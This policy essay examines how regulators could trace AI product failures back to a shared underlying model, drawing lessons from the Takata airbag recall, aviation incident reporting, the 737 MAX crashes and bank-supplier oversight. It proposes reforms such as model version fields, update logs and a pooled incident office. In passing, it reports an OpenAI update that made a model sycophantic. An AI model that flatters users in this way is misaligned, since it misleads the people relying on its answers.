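Takata, a Japanese company, made airbag inflators for many carmakers. Some inflators burst when the airbag went off and fired metal fragments at the people in the car. Borris (2015) gave NHTSA's account of the case in *Supplemental Statement for the Record*. The first rupture the agency linked to the defect happened in a Honda Civic in Arizona in February 2007. A Honda airbag had also ruptured in Alabama in 2004, but Honda and Takata called that an anomaly.

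Takata then gave a series of explanations, and carmakers based their recalls on them:

| Date | Takata's explanation | Recall | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | Workers mishandled the propellant during six weeks in 2000 | 3,940 Hondas | Airbags ruptured in Hondas outside the recall |
| February 2010 | One press, the "Stokes", made bad propellant wafers | All Honda inflators that might contain them | A rupture outside the recall led to another expansion in 2011 |
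| April 2013 | Bad wafers got past a reject mechanism, and others got damp at a Mexican plant | Passenger airbags from five carmakers | Six more ruptured outside the recall |
| May 2015 | Years of heat and humidity damaged the inflators | Driver and passenger airbags nationwide | NHTSA confirmed the root cause a year later |

Takata could tell from its production records which press had made which wafers, and Honda could work out which cars might contain them. The investigation was held up because the companies were tracing the wrong parts. In November 2009, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Honda's recalls, but it accepted the explanation about the press and closed the inquiry. Knowing a model's version number may likewise not be enough to settle where a fault lies.

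Complaints from car owners did more to correct the mistake. Between August 2013 and April 2014, NHTSA received three reports of ruptures in cars that no recall covered. Takata confirmed them and disclosed three others. All six cars had been used only in Florida or Puerto Rico. In June 2014, NHTSA held a call with Takata and the affected carmakers, who agreed to collect inflators from cars in hot, humid places and test them. NHTSA could bring them together because it regulates every carmaker. No single sector regulator could do that for a model that fails in a hospital, an insurer and a shop.

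In May 2015, Takata admitted the defect, and the recall grew to nearly 34 million vehicles, according to *U.S Department of Transportation Announces Steps to Address Takata Air Bag Defects* (2015). By that October, NHTSA knew of 121 ruptures, about one for every 280,000 recalled vehicles. The rate per airbag that went off would be much higher. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2016) announced that NHTSA had confirmed the root cause on 4 May 2016, more than nine years after the rupture in Arizona, and added another 35–40 million inflators to the recall. Associated Press' *Takata recall of 10M inflators could be last of air bag saga* (2020) put the eventual American total at about 70 million inflators and reported that the last batch alone affected 14 carmakers. BTW Media (2026) cites NHTSA's count of 28 deaths in the United States.

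If the product maker stores the model's version name with each answer, investigators could use it to identify which answers came from a faulty version, much as production records helped identify faulty inflators. Medical device identifiers don't allow this because they identify the finished product, not the model inside it. Dated records would be more useful for models than for inflators because developers update models much more often than Takata changed a press.

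Old models are harder to collect than old inflators. Investigators could take an inflator out of a 12-year-old car, but a retired model may no longer exist. If its developer kept a copy, that would be better evidence than any inflator, because it doesn't decay and testers can run it thousands of times without destroying it. They would still have to reproduce the conditions in which it fails. Takata's inflators were most dangerous in humid places, and a model might fail only when it gets scanned documents or one product maker's instructions.

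### What aviation adds: protected reports and recorders

Aviation regulators collect reports of problems before they cause a crash. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report mistakes and near misses. NASA can't punish them, and its analysts can phone them for missing details before removing their names. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

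NASA publishes many of the confidential aviation reports it receives. It withholds the reporter's identity but includes the type of aircraft, which anyone looking for a faulty part needs to know. Patient safety organisations in healthcare also promise confidentiality, but regulators usually can't see the information they hold.

That arrangement could work for AI without much change, and it would bring in reports of near misses, such as when a doctor deletes a drug that the AI made up from a draft note. But unlike a pilot, who always knows the type of aircraft, a nurse may not know which model is involved, so protecting people who report would produce more reports without making them more specific.

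After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It is independent of the FAA and cannot write safety rules or fine anyone, and the law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages. It can subpoena evidence, and it brings in engineers from the manufacturer and the airline, but not their lawyers or insurers. Companies therefore help to explain failures that they might otherwise have reason to hide. The manufacturer's engineers could steer the inquiry, as Takata's explanations steered Honda and NHTSA, but the board controls the investigation and can check their explanations against other evidence.

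Much of that evidence comes from the flight recorders. One stores at least the last 25 hours of measurements, such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls, and another records the sound in the cockpit. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how much they can reveal about software that a whole fleet shares:

1. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people.
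2. On 1 November, divers recovered the flight data recorder. Its data showed the aircraft repeatedly pushing its own nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.
3. On 7 November, the FAA warned every airline flying the MAX that a wrong reading from one sensor could cause this, and ordered a change to the flight manual.
4. On 10 March 2019, the same software contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157 people.
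5. On 13 March, the FAA grounded the MAX.

Investigators took only nine days after the first MAX crash to warn about the sensor and the automatic nose-down commands, compared with nine years in the Takata case. But finding the fault quickly didn't make up for a weak remedy. In December 2018, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, yet the plane kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

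Recorders suit language models well because a model's answers can vary, and a record of what the system did saves investigators from having to reproduce an answer. Text also takes up little space. But the records of a rented model are spread over several companies, whereas an aircraft carries its own recorders. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Those rules don't apply yet, and the Act doesn't clearly require logs to contain everything needed for a replay.

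AI has no counterpart to the NTSB. The board can investigate automated vehicles, and Claims Journal reported that it opened its own inquiry into the Santa Monica collision. It has no such role when a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose. Even an investigator with the same powers would have to choose among thousands of small failures, few of them as obvious as a plane crash.

### Bank regulators can go to the supplier

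Banks depend on outside companies for computing, payments and data, and their regulators have obtained powers over some of those companies directly.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services and give it to their regulator. For services that support important functions, the register also covers the subcontractors that matter most. EU authorities use the registers to find suppliers that many firms depend on, and designate these as critical. They can then demand documents from a critical supplier, question its staff and inspect its premises. A supplier that refuses can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

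The registers would be the most useful tool for an agency tracing a shared model. If chatbots at three banks went wrong in the same week, an official could look up which suppliers the banks shared. The FDA and CMS have no such list. Even a DORA register wouldn't give the model version, and it might miss a developer several contracts away from the bank.

The first list of critical suppliers, published on 18 November 2025, named 19 companies. None was a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. But the list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to general-purpose models, so the authorities may already be able to ask about models that banks rent through them. The authorities update the list every year.

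The UK's critical third parties regime took effect on 1 January 2025. The Treasury designates a supplier, and the Bank of England and the financial regulators then oversee it. A designated company must tell the regulators and its affected customers about serious incidents, which would spare each bank from discovering a model fault for itself. But in January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee found that the Treasury hadn't designated anyone. It urged ministers to designate, by the end of the year, the AI and cloud companies they considered critical.

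Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, American bank regulators can examine a company that performs certain services for a bank as if the bank were doing the work itself, without having to designate the company first. The Act covers bookkeeping and similar tasks, so a model that summarises loan applications might qualify, while one that helps staff write emails might not. The regulator of credit unions has no equivalent power.

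Financial authorities have warned openly about relying on a few AI models. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, listed dependence on a small number of AI suppliers among its main concerns. Eleven months later, it reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring this dependence and lacked data. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk at once.

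A 2024 UK survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority gives some support to that concern. The three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all the suppliers that firms named. About a third of firms said they fully understood the AI they used, while 46% said they understood it only partially, often because someone else had built it.

Power over suppliers works better for AI than part numbers do, because it applies even when the model runs on somebody else's servers. An examiner can go to the company that has the old versions, the update history and the server records. But these regimes grew out of worries about outages and cyberattacks. Under DORA, a bank has to notify its regulator of a major technology incident within 24 hours of noticing it, and the tests for "major" include how long a service was down and how many clients were affected. A model that misread the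 applicant's income in one loan application in 200 would cause no downtime, and the bank might see nothing to report.

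## Which reforms would let agencies trace failures to models?

No single agency collects reports of AI failures from hospitals, insurers, shops and banks. The nearest substitutes are public databases of AI incidents, which rely mostly on news reports.

### What the public databases record

Anyone can submit a news report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and its editors decide whether to add it. Each entry gathers the reports about one event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches the news automatically and groups articles by event.

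*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged both incident databases with a similar one and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The paper mainly examines whether companies had warned investors about such harms, which could be checked for 1,901 incidents. Companies reported the specific incident in their filings in only 33 of these cases (1.7%). Almost everything else in the databases comes from outside the company.

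To match a failure to a model update, an investigator needs to know when the harm began, but the databases record this for fewer than half of the 9,001 incidents. Where both dates were known, the database's own date was a median of 117 days after the harm began, so an analyst relying on it could easily suspect the wrong update.

The records also list no organisation that provided or deployed the AI in 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents that involved misuse or malicious actors. That is understandable, since a deepfake seldom comes with the name of the program that made it.

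No good figure exists for how often the databases identify the model underneath a product. The AIID has a field for the developer, but its definition includes whoever produced "either the parts or the whole intelligent system", so it doesn't separate a model developer from a product maker. When Allmendinger and colleagues also counted suppliers of components such as general-purpose models, they could add only 53 incidents. But they looked only at companies that file with the US securities regulator, a group that excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, so the small number doesn't show that shared models are rarely involved.

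*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines what companies did after AI incidents. Of the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) in March 2025, almost 45% involved a system developed and deployed by the same organisation, which makes it fairly clear whom to ask about the failure. In 9.4%, neither the developer nor the deployer was known. The database's editors had tagged 163 news reports as responses to incidents, but only five were official statements that a company had made on its own initiative. In those five, the companies expressed an intention to learn but did not explain what they had learned.

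Richards and colleagues found no responses to incidents in which another business had deployed a large company's language model. In one of these incidents, the streaming site Twitch temporarily banned an AI-generated sitcom for transphobic and homophobic dialogue. Some companies may have responded in places the editors didn't look, and the tagging began only in 2023. Even so, the databases are least helpful when another business has deployed the model, which is when a regulator would most need the developer's account.

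Mengesha and colleagues warn that databases built from news reports also over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English, and miss harms that are chronic or spread thinly. An update that made 50 products slightly worse might never make the news.

### A design for pooling reports

An official incident reporting system could collect information that journalists don't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, pesticides and dams, and identifies seven choices that designers of such a system must make.

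Suppose that the FDA, CMS, the FTC and other agencies go on collecting their own reports, and each sends a short record of every case involving AI to a central office. The office groups the records by model. The seven choices might then look like this:

| Dimension | The options | A choice for this design |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or holding companies accountable | The office learns; the agencies punish |
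| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments | People and product makers report to their usual agency, and model developers to the office |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and rights, with security handled separately |
| How far the risk has gone | Hazards, situations that expose someone to them, near misses or actual harm | Near misses and actual harm |
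| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory for companies after serious harm, otherwise voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential for individuals |
| What happens next | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | The office alerts agencies, which decide what to do |

Separating the goals is the least obvious choice. Wei and Heim explain that few systems pursue both goals, because they require conflicting designs. A nurse or engineer who expects a fine won't volunteer a mistake. Under this design, the office would have no power to punish, and an agency that wanted to fine a company would have to gather its own evidence.

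The reporting system should include near misses because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A doctor who deletes an invented drug from a model's draft note has caught the same fault that another doctor might miss, and can report it before it harms a patient.

Some evidence suggests that pooling reports works when different people see different parts of a problem. In the longer version of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) describe a study of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other systems contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that someone else had filed. However, these collisions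 are much easier to recognise than a model's bad summary, and by the study's estimate 91% of them were being reported.

A poorly coordinated system could make matters worse. Wei and Heim point to American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have imposed at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. If each agency designed its own AI form, a company might report one failure five times in five formats, and the reports would be hard to combine. Under this design, agencies would forward a copy of each report in a common format, so nobody would have to file twice.

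### Which link would each reform repair?

The central office is one of six reforms that would help with tracing. Each repairs a different part of the chain from harm to remedy:

| Reform | What it would make easier | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A model and version field | Naming the model in a report | Product makers |
| A parts list for AI products | Naming the model when the reporter can't | Product makers |
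| Notice of model updates | Matching a failure to a change | Model developers |
| Record keeping | Testing whether the model was at fault | Product makers and model developers |
| A shared incident office | Comparing reports across products | Government |
| A power to question model developers | Testing the model and getting it repaired | Government and model developers |

These reforms would help agencies make better use of the reports people already file, but none would do much to help a patient notice a harm or suspect that AI was involved.

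### A field for the model

The easiest reform is to add fields for the model's name and version to the forms that agencies already use. Sidhu and colleagues have drafted a template that makes both compulsory. They report that the European Commission's template instead identifies the product, by its entry in an EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software version.

Their template also lets people add facts as they emerge. A reporter marks each report as initial, follow-up or final, and a shared number links them. A nurse could report a wrong dose on the first day with only the product's name, and the product maker could add the model version a week later.

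The draft needs some changes to work for a product built on someone else's model. It doesn't have separate fields for the product and the underlying model, although a reporter can fill in the section once for each system involved. Reporters can mark a date as known, estimated or unknown, but they can't do the same for the model's name. A nurse who has to enter something may guess "ChatGPT", which is worse than leaving the field blank if the guess is wrong.

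The main objection is that naming a model on an injury report makes the model seem at fault. The template makes this worse because the section covers systems that may have contributed to the incident, so a reporter who names a model is already making an accusation. It would be better to require every report about a product that contains a model to name the model in use, whatever the complaint. The name would then be a routine fact, like the make of a car in a crash report. This would also prevent the distortion that arises when people name the model mainly in complaints about invented facts.

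Popular models would still attract the most reports. Suppose model A handles 300 million requests a month and appears in 600 reports, while model B handles 50 million and appears in 150:

600 / 300 million = 2 reports per million requests

150 / 50 million = 3 reports per million requests

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely they use a system and how often it does harm, so analysts should estimate use and harm separately. If an agency published counts by model, it would also need to publish usage figures, because a newspaper that printed only the totals could blame the wrong model. Developers would have to supply those figures.

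### A parts list

A form field still depends on whoever fills it in. With a parts list, often called an AI bill of materials, the product maker instead tells the regulator in advance which models a product contains. The idea comes from software. Since 2023, US law has required the makers of many internet-connected medical devices to give the FDA a list of the software components inside them. A model that runs on another company's servers might be missing from that list because it isn't inside the device.

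In the invented case of 1,000 harmful events, naming the model in every report that mentioned AI raised the number of traceable reports from five to 25. With a parts list, an analyst could link all 100 reports to a model by looking up the product's name, which is on nearly every report. Some of the extra reports would concern broken screens or login faults, but the list would also cover reports in which nobody suspected the AI, which a field for the model's name would miss.

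A useful entry would record how the model was modified as well as its name. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank the ways a company can adapt a general-purpose model, from writing instructions for it to using it to train a smaller model. They propose a database of models and their modifications. If an investigator knew that 40 products used a model almost unchanged and ten used retrained versions, they could check whether the fault appeared in both groups. If it appeared only in the ten, the retraining would be the more likely cause.

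Product makers would have to keep the list current, and a small company may change models several times a year. Some products also send each request to whichever of several models is cheapest or best suited, so a list can show only which models might have answered. Makers of those products would have to save the model's name with every answer.

Companies may object that the list would reveal trade secrets, since competitors would learn which supplier a company uses and perhaps how it built its product. Attackers could also use the list to find hospitals that depend on a model with a known weakness. These are good reasons to keep the list confidential, but a regulator can still use it.

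### Notice of updates

The usual proposal is to require developers to report important changes to their models, but a developer can misjudge which changes matter, as OpenAI did with the update that made its model sycophantic. Requiring a log of every change would remove the need for that judgement.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend a complete, dated record of changes to a model, including updates, further training, and changes to its safety filters and the tools it can use. A developer could automatically share the dates and affected versions with product makers and the incident office, and reserve formal notices for new versions. The record should also cover server changes, since some of these degraded Claude's responses in August 2025.

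Frequent model changes would make the log less useful, as developers could point out, but it would still narrow the search. If a developer makes 30 changes a month and the reports date the start of a problem only to within a week, about seven changes could be the cause, few enough for the developer to test each one. Without the log, outsiders have no specific changes to test. The entries needn't reveal how the developer changed the model, so the risk to trade secrets is small.

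### Keeping the evidence

An agency that suspects a model caused a failure can't confirm it if the evidence is gone. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies record inputs, outputs, model versions and settings in a form that would reveal tampering. They also reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI companies and found that only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly covered attribution after a model leaves the company. NVIDIA's method is a watermark, which can show that its model produced a text but not why the text was wrong. The companies may do more than they publish.

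Hacker and Holweg argue for also keeping the original version of a model. Testers could then check whether a harmful answer comes from the original or from the product maker's changes. This would have helped in a dispute recorded in the AI Incident Database (AIID) about a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which made many more errors than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer pointed out that customers could tailor the tool. If the original had been stored, someone could have run it and a customer's version on the same patients.

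They also argue that it is reasonable to blame the adaptation if the original model behaves well under standard tests. This inference is too quick, because a new version can fail only in combination with one product's instructions, which standard tests won't include. The developer's test should therefore use the product's real inputs before anyone treats the result as clearing the model.

Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping records, because the best evidence about a medical product is full of medical details. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and cite research in which people recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data, so removing names is not enough to protect privacy.

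Shorter storage and fewer copies would reduce the danger. For example, a product maker could keep complete records for 90 days and then delete them unless someone had complained. In the invented dosing case, where the developer first heard of the problem on day 40, a 90-day rule would have preserved the request that was deleted under a 30-day rule. The central office would need only the date, product, model version, type of problem and severity, not the patient's file.

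Fear of lawsuits could also undermine record keeping. Wei and Heim cite evidence that some firms deliberately document less because they expect opponents to use the documents in court. A voluntary standard would give those firms an advantage, so the minimum contents of the record should be compulsory.

### A shared office and the power to ask questions

The incident office would be the first place where an official could see that a symptom checker, an insurer's review tool and a shop's chatbot had gone wrong in the same week and used the same model. It could start small, and would mainly need analysts, a secure database and an effort to get agencies to use the same categories.

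Who runs the office matters as much as what it collects. Wei and Heim report that people trust systems run by bodies that can't punish them, and that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might reflect badly on their own work. When American railways copied NASA's aviation reporting system, which Wei and Heim describe as the gold standard, only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information, so a purely voluntary office might also struggle to attract and keep members.

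Compulsory reporting rules also need careful wording. Wei and Heim cite research on American data-breach laws, some of which exempted breaches of encrypted data. Companies then didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. The state AI laws' exemption for harm to which the model "did not materially contribute" could let companies avoid reporting in a similar way. It would be safer to require a report whenever the model's output was involved in a serious harm.

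The office also needs answers from developers. The FTC can already demand them, and European health authorities will be able to go through the AI Office, but the FDA can't question a developer that makes no medical claims. A narrow power would be enough for most cases:

1. The office notices an unusual group of reports about one model.
2. It asks the developer which versions were running on the relevant dates and what changed.
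3. If the dates fit, it asks the developer to run a set of test cases on the old and new versions, or to let an independent laboratory run them.
4. It sends the results to the agencies responsible for the products.

Developers would probably object that officials could use the procedure to look for trade secrets, and that a leak would be impossible to undo. The procedure limits that risk because officials can ask questions only after a pattern appears in the reports, and the developer doesn't have to hand over weights or training data. A more awkward objection is that the developer would be supplying the evidence against itself and might choose settings that hide the fault. The office should therefore be able to insist on outside testing when the stakes are high.

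If hospitals heard that the office was investigating a model, they might switch off 50 products that use it, including many that help patients, even if the model turned out not to be at fault. The office should share early suspicions only with the developer and the agencies, and warn the public only when waiting would be dangerous. It would sometimes warn too early and sometimes too late.

### Which reports would anyone read?

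All of these reforms would produce more paperwork, and the number of recorded incidents was already rising fast. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, report that monthly incidents recorded by the OECD's monitor rose from about 20 in 2018 to a peak of 844 in early 2024. Some of that rise reflects wider use of AI and more attention from journalists, but officials would still have to read the reports.

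Cebrian and colleagues simulated a supervisor who can't keep up. In an average month, 25 reports arrive from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and five from experts. The supervisor has the capacity for only half the work. Each report gets a priority score, which rises with how easily people could run into the problem (a number from 0 to 1) and how much damage it could do:

priority = ln(1 + accessibility × damage)

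They ran 100 simulations for each of four ways to choose reports:

| How the supervisor chooses | Average potential damage per report handled |
|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 181 |
| At random | 205 |
| Highest priority first | 559 |
| High priority, balanced across types of risk | 458 |

Choosing by priority directs effort to the worst problems, but the simulation can't show that experts find worse problems than users do, because Cebrian and colleagues assumed this by giving expert reports a much higher scale of damage. Under their assumptions, an expert report also takes about five times as much work, on average, as an ordinary user's.

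When people can react to how their reports are treated, a source becomes keener to report if the supervisor handles an unusually large share of its reports, and loses interest if it is neglected. Over time, experts reported more, while users and public testers reported less. Problems that got little attention, such as poor user experience and harmful content, then came back. A supervisor in that position would see fewer user complaints and might conclude that things were improving.

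Cebrian and colleagues also tried their method on about 152,000 real ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content. This tested how the rules sort cases, but it couldn't test the loss of interest, because no one had sent those conversations to a supervisor and waited for a reply.

The loss of interest would matter a great deal for tracing models, since a fault in a shared model may first appear as many small complaints. Take an ordinary complaint with an accessibility of 0.7 and potential damage of 150, and an expert report with 0.3 and 1,500:

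ln(1 + 0.7 × 150) ≈ 4.7

ln(1 + 0.3 × 1,500) ≈ 6.1

The expert report wins every time. But if the office notices that ten of the complaints concern the same model and the same fault, it can treat them as one problem with ten times the damage:

ln(1 + 0.7 × 1,500) ≈ 7.0

Grouping reports by model before ranking them would reduce the reading and keep minor complaints about the same model from being passed over one at a time. This works only if the agency knows which model each product uses. The agency should also read a random sample of low-priority reports, and tell people what happened to the ones they filed so that they keep reporting.

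### Existing agencies or a new body?

Supporters of existing agencies can argue that judging harm requires knowledge of the field. A tenfold error in a dose may be trivial for one drug and fatal for another, and a specialist in language models won't know which. The FDA knows what a normal rate of missed diagnoses looks like, and CMS knows when a denial breaks Medicare's rules. These agencies can already recall devices, fine insurers or go to court, and doctors and companies know where to find them. A new regulator would need years to build the same expertise, powers and relationships, and companies would have to satisfy both it and the existing agencies. Wei and Heim add that local or industry-specific systems handle incidents of limited scope better.

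In its March 2026 recommendations to Congress on AI law, the White House favoured relying on existing agencies with subject expertise and on industry-led standards, and opposed creating any new federal body to make rules for AI.

The UK has also relied on its existing regulators since 2023, when its government asked them to apply five shared principles, including safety and fairness, in their own fields. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in 2024 that the government lacked central, up-to-date information on AI incidents, and that the regulators' own reports would probably miss new kinds of harm from the most advanced models. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities' "wait-and-see" approach to AI as a danger to consumers. The AI Security Institute, a central UK body, tests models, but Allmendinger and colleagues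 note that such institutes can't impose fines.

The first argument for a body that oversees models is that no single sector agency can see when the same fault appears in other sectors. Even if the FDA investigated every faulty medical product perfectly, it might never learn that an insurer's tool had the same fault. Testing language models also takes scarce skills, so it makes little sense for ten agencies to each hire a team to examine the same model. Developers might also prefer to answer one office's questions rather than ten slightly different sets. The EU has gone furthest in this direction with its AI Office, and New York is setting up an office for the largest developers. According to Wei and Heim, much of the research on AI governance also favours official or centralised reporting.

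That argument is persuasive about detecting patterns but much less so about deciding how to respond. A central body might find that an update had doubled the errors in 50 products, but it would still need the FDA to judge whether patients were safer with a flawed product or with none. The central body could also grow too close to the few developers it dealt with, a danger that Wei and Heim raise about collaborative reporting schemes. Nobody has yet pooled reports by model across sectors, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

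The two positions disagree more about rule-making than about tracing. An office that pools reports but makes no rules seems to fit the White House's recommendations, and Wei and Heim's evidence suggests that people would trust it more because it could not make rules. It would need another body to compel developers to answer. In the United States, the FTC could do that under its present authority, but it would mainly need an agreement to share confidential answers with agencies such as the FDA and CMS.
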